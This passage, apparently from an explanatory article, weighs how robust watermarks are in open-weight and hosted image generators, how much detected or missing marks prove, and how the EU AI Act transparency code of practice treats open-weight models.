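The paper doesn't convert these averages into detection rates, but a rough calculation is possible. With 64 bits, a threshold of 51 matches keeps the false positive rate just below one in a million. If errors in different bits were independent, the detector would catch these shares of images:

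| Fine-tuning | Diffusion model | Autoregressive model |
|---|---:|---:|
| Gentle | about 75% | about 30% |
| Aggressive | about 6% | about 1% |

The test covered only ordinary customisation, so it probably understates what a determined attacker could do by choosing more varied images and training for longer. On the web page for its watermarking tools, Meta says DistSeal "secures open-source models", but according to the paper's conclusion, removal is still possible.

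A developer therefore has to judge which kind of change is more likely. Rebuffi and colleagues recommend marking the generator when an unmarked decoder is already public. That makes sense, but many people download open-weight models to customise them, and doing so may weaken the mark.

### What does a detected or missing mark prove?

Suppose a platform receives a million images, 10,000 of them from one watermarked open-weight model. Unaltered copies of the model produced 9,000 of these, and copies with a retrained decoder produced the other 1,000. Suppose also the detector catches 99% of the images from unaltered copies and 6% of those from altered copies, roughly as in the Stable Signature and Duke experiments.

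The detector would then flag about 8,970 of the model's images. With a threshold of 41 matching bits out of 48, it would flag fewer than one of the other 990,000 images on average. So if nobody is forging the mark, a flagged image almost certainly came from the model. A missing mark is also informative for an image picked at random, because it reduces the chance that the image came from the model from one in a hundred to about one in a thousand.

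Finding no mark is much less informative when somebody made the image to deceive. For example, investigators might think there is an even chance that this model produced a photograph of a politician taking a bribe. If nine out of ten people who make such fakes with this model use an altered copy, the detector will miss about 85% of these fakes. Finding no mark would then lower the probability only from 50% to 46%. It would also not show that the photograph was real, because a different generator could have made it.

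A detected mark is stronger evidence, but the false positive rate covers only accidental matches, not forgery, which is possible for anyone who obtains the extractor. The marked decoder also adds its signature to every image it produces, including a real photograph that someone has run through the model to remove a blemish. A detected signature can therefore show that the pixels came from the decoder, but not that the scene is invented. With public weights, anyone could exploit this to discredit a genuine photograph by running it through the model.

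### How do hosted services compare?

A hosted service keeps the weights on its own servers, so its users can't retrain the model, replace the decoder or skip the marking step. Rebuffi and colleagues report that companies mostly use post-hoc watermarks.

Users of a hosted service can still edit the images they receive, and sometimes this prevents the watermark from being detected. In July 2026 Meta previewed a detector for pictures from its generator Muse Image, which carry an invisible watermark called Content Seal. Reuters generated 40 images, and the detector recognised all of them but missed 55% after Reuters cropped them to roughly a third or a half of their size, according to The Next Web's *Meta’s AI detector can’t catch its own cropped fakes*.

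With a sample of only forty images, the true miss rate for crops like these could be anywhere from about 40% to 70%. Even a 40% miss rate would be poor for such a common edit, especially as Meta's website said the detector could recognise cropped images. Meta replied that the tool was still a preview and that heavy cropping might destroy the signal.

According to the University at Buffalo's *Meta AI image detector fails to identify some of its own cropped* (2026), Siwei Lyu, who studies image forensics but had not evaluated Meta's tool, told Reuters that the effect of an edit depends on how the watermark is designed. The Stable Signature experiments support this. In them, the detector still caught 84% of images after a crop that kept only a tenth of the picture. The two tests used different images and probably different thresholds, so they don't show which watermark is more robust, but they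 suggest that a watermark can survive cropping.

Outsiders also need a way to read the mark. Indicator's *AI generators are now required to offer detection tools* examined thirteen companies and found that seven appeared to have no dedicated public detector. Offering one for Stable Signature would be awkward because the extractor has to stay private. The developer could run it on a server and return only the result, but would have to limit how often people could use it, since an attacker could otherwise edit and recheck an image until the mark disappeared.

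### Is an imperfect mark worth having?

After the Reuters test, Sarah Barrington, an AI researcher at Berkeley, defended imperfect watermarks, arguing that catching 90% of AI images would still be a great improvement on catching none. The same defence applies to open-weight models. Most people who download a model want to make pictures, and if the watermarked version is the default, many will never change it. Retraining a decoder to remove the watermark also takes more effort and skill than deleting a line of code.

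Critics reply that these are the wrong people to catch. The Next Web wrote that the people most likely to strip a signal are the ones detectors are meant to stop. The effort of removing a watermark may not deter many others either, because once somebody publishes an altered decoder, everyone else can download it.

Both sides can be right because they have different uses in mind. A platform that wants to label most AI images, or a developer that wants to keep its own output out of future training data, can accept a detector that misses some. A court or newspaper trying to establish where one suspicious picture came from can't conclude from a missing mark that the picture isn't AI-generated. The case for watermarking also depends on how many people use altered copies of the model, which the experiments on Stable Signature and DistSeal don't measure.

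### What does the EU require?

Article 50 of the EU's AI Act requires providers of AI systems to mark generated images in a form that software can detect. A voluntary code of practice sets out one way to comply, and about 190 organisations had signed it by the end of July 2026, according to the European Commission.

In *First Draft Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content*, Bontcheva, Bechmann and colleagues (2025) proposed that signatories who release open-weight models should encode a watermark in the weights during training. Their glossary acknowledged that the security of such a watermark is "inherently limited", because its key has to be shipped with the model, at least implicitly.

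Under the draft, signatories would also have to assess their marks against deliberate attacks, including copying, removal and "amortisation attacks", in which an attacker does one difficult task and reuses the result to make later attacks easier. Retraining a decoder fits that definition well. A developer who followed the draft would have had to put a mark in the weights and test it against the kind of attack that had already defeated Stable Signature.

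By April 2026 the open-weight measure was in doubt. The human rights organisation WITNESS, in its *Input to the Second Draft of the Code of Practice* (2026), urged the drafters to keep it. WITNESS argued that without the measure, people who use open weights privately or informally would have no obligation at any point, and nothing would slow people spreading disinformation. It accepted that feasibility was a real concern and proposed dividing the work. Developers would mark the original model, people who fine-tune it would preserve the mark where they could, and platforms that host models would make sure the mark was still there or add one.

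That proposal would address some weaknesses of in-model marks. For instance, a hosting platform could refuse to distribute altered decoders, which would make them harder to find. But the proposal would do little against someone who retrains a model at home and publishes only the images.

The final code of 10 June 2026, *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* (Bontcheva, Bechmann and colleagues, 2026), dropped the measure and contains no separate requirement for open-weight models. It encourages developers to build watermarking into their models, but defines "encouraged" as voluntary. Slaughter and May's *Transparency of AI-generated content* (2026) calls this a significant change and notes that it matches the law, since Article 50 places duties on AI systems and not on the models inside them. On that reading, the change doesn't imply a judgment about whether the watermarks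 work.

For images that may circulate online, the final code generally requires at least two layers of marking. One is metadata, information stored in the image file, with a digital signature that reveals tampering. The other is an invisible watermark. Metadata can disappear when a program re-encodes the file, while a watermark is designed to survive this, as Meta's *Video Invisible Watermarking at Scale* (2025) explains. The digital signature is hard to forge as long as the signing key stays secret.

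On a user's own computer, neither layer is secure. The user can delete the metadata, and a program that signs images locally has to contain the signing key. Bontcheva and colleagues waive the secrecy requirement where local use makes the key impossible to protect.

According to Wilson Sonsini (2026), marks must also survive common edits such as cropping and recompression, as well as attempts to remove them. The AI Act requires this only "as far as this is technically feasible", which leaves open how much resistance is enough. Stable Signature would fail if regulators expected a mark to survive removal attempts by a user who controls the weights, but it would do much better if they tested only finished images from an unaltered model.

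These duties apply to a company that builds a service on a downloaded model, whether or not the model came with a watermark. The company can rely on the developer's watermark or add its own post-hoc one, though the two may interfere. When Rebuffi and colleagues added a second watermark to images from their marked diffusion model, the average bit accuracy of the first fell by seven to eight percentage points, and by more than 20 after a combination of edits. In their autoregressive model, the average fell by less than one point.

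Dropping the open-weight measure therefore matters most for people who run models on their own machines, the group WITNESS was worried about. Signatories to the final code must prohibit users from deliberately removing metadata marks, but a note in the documentation is enough for models under free and open-source licences.
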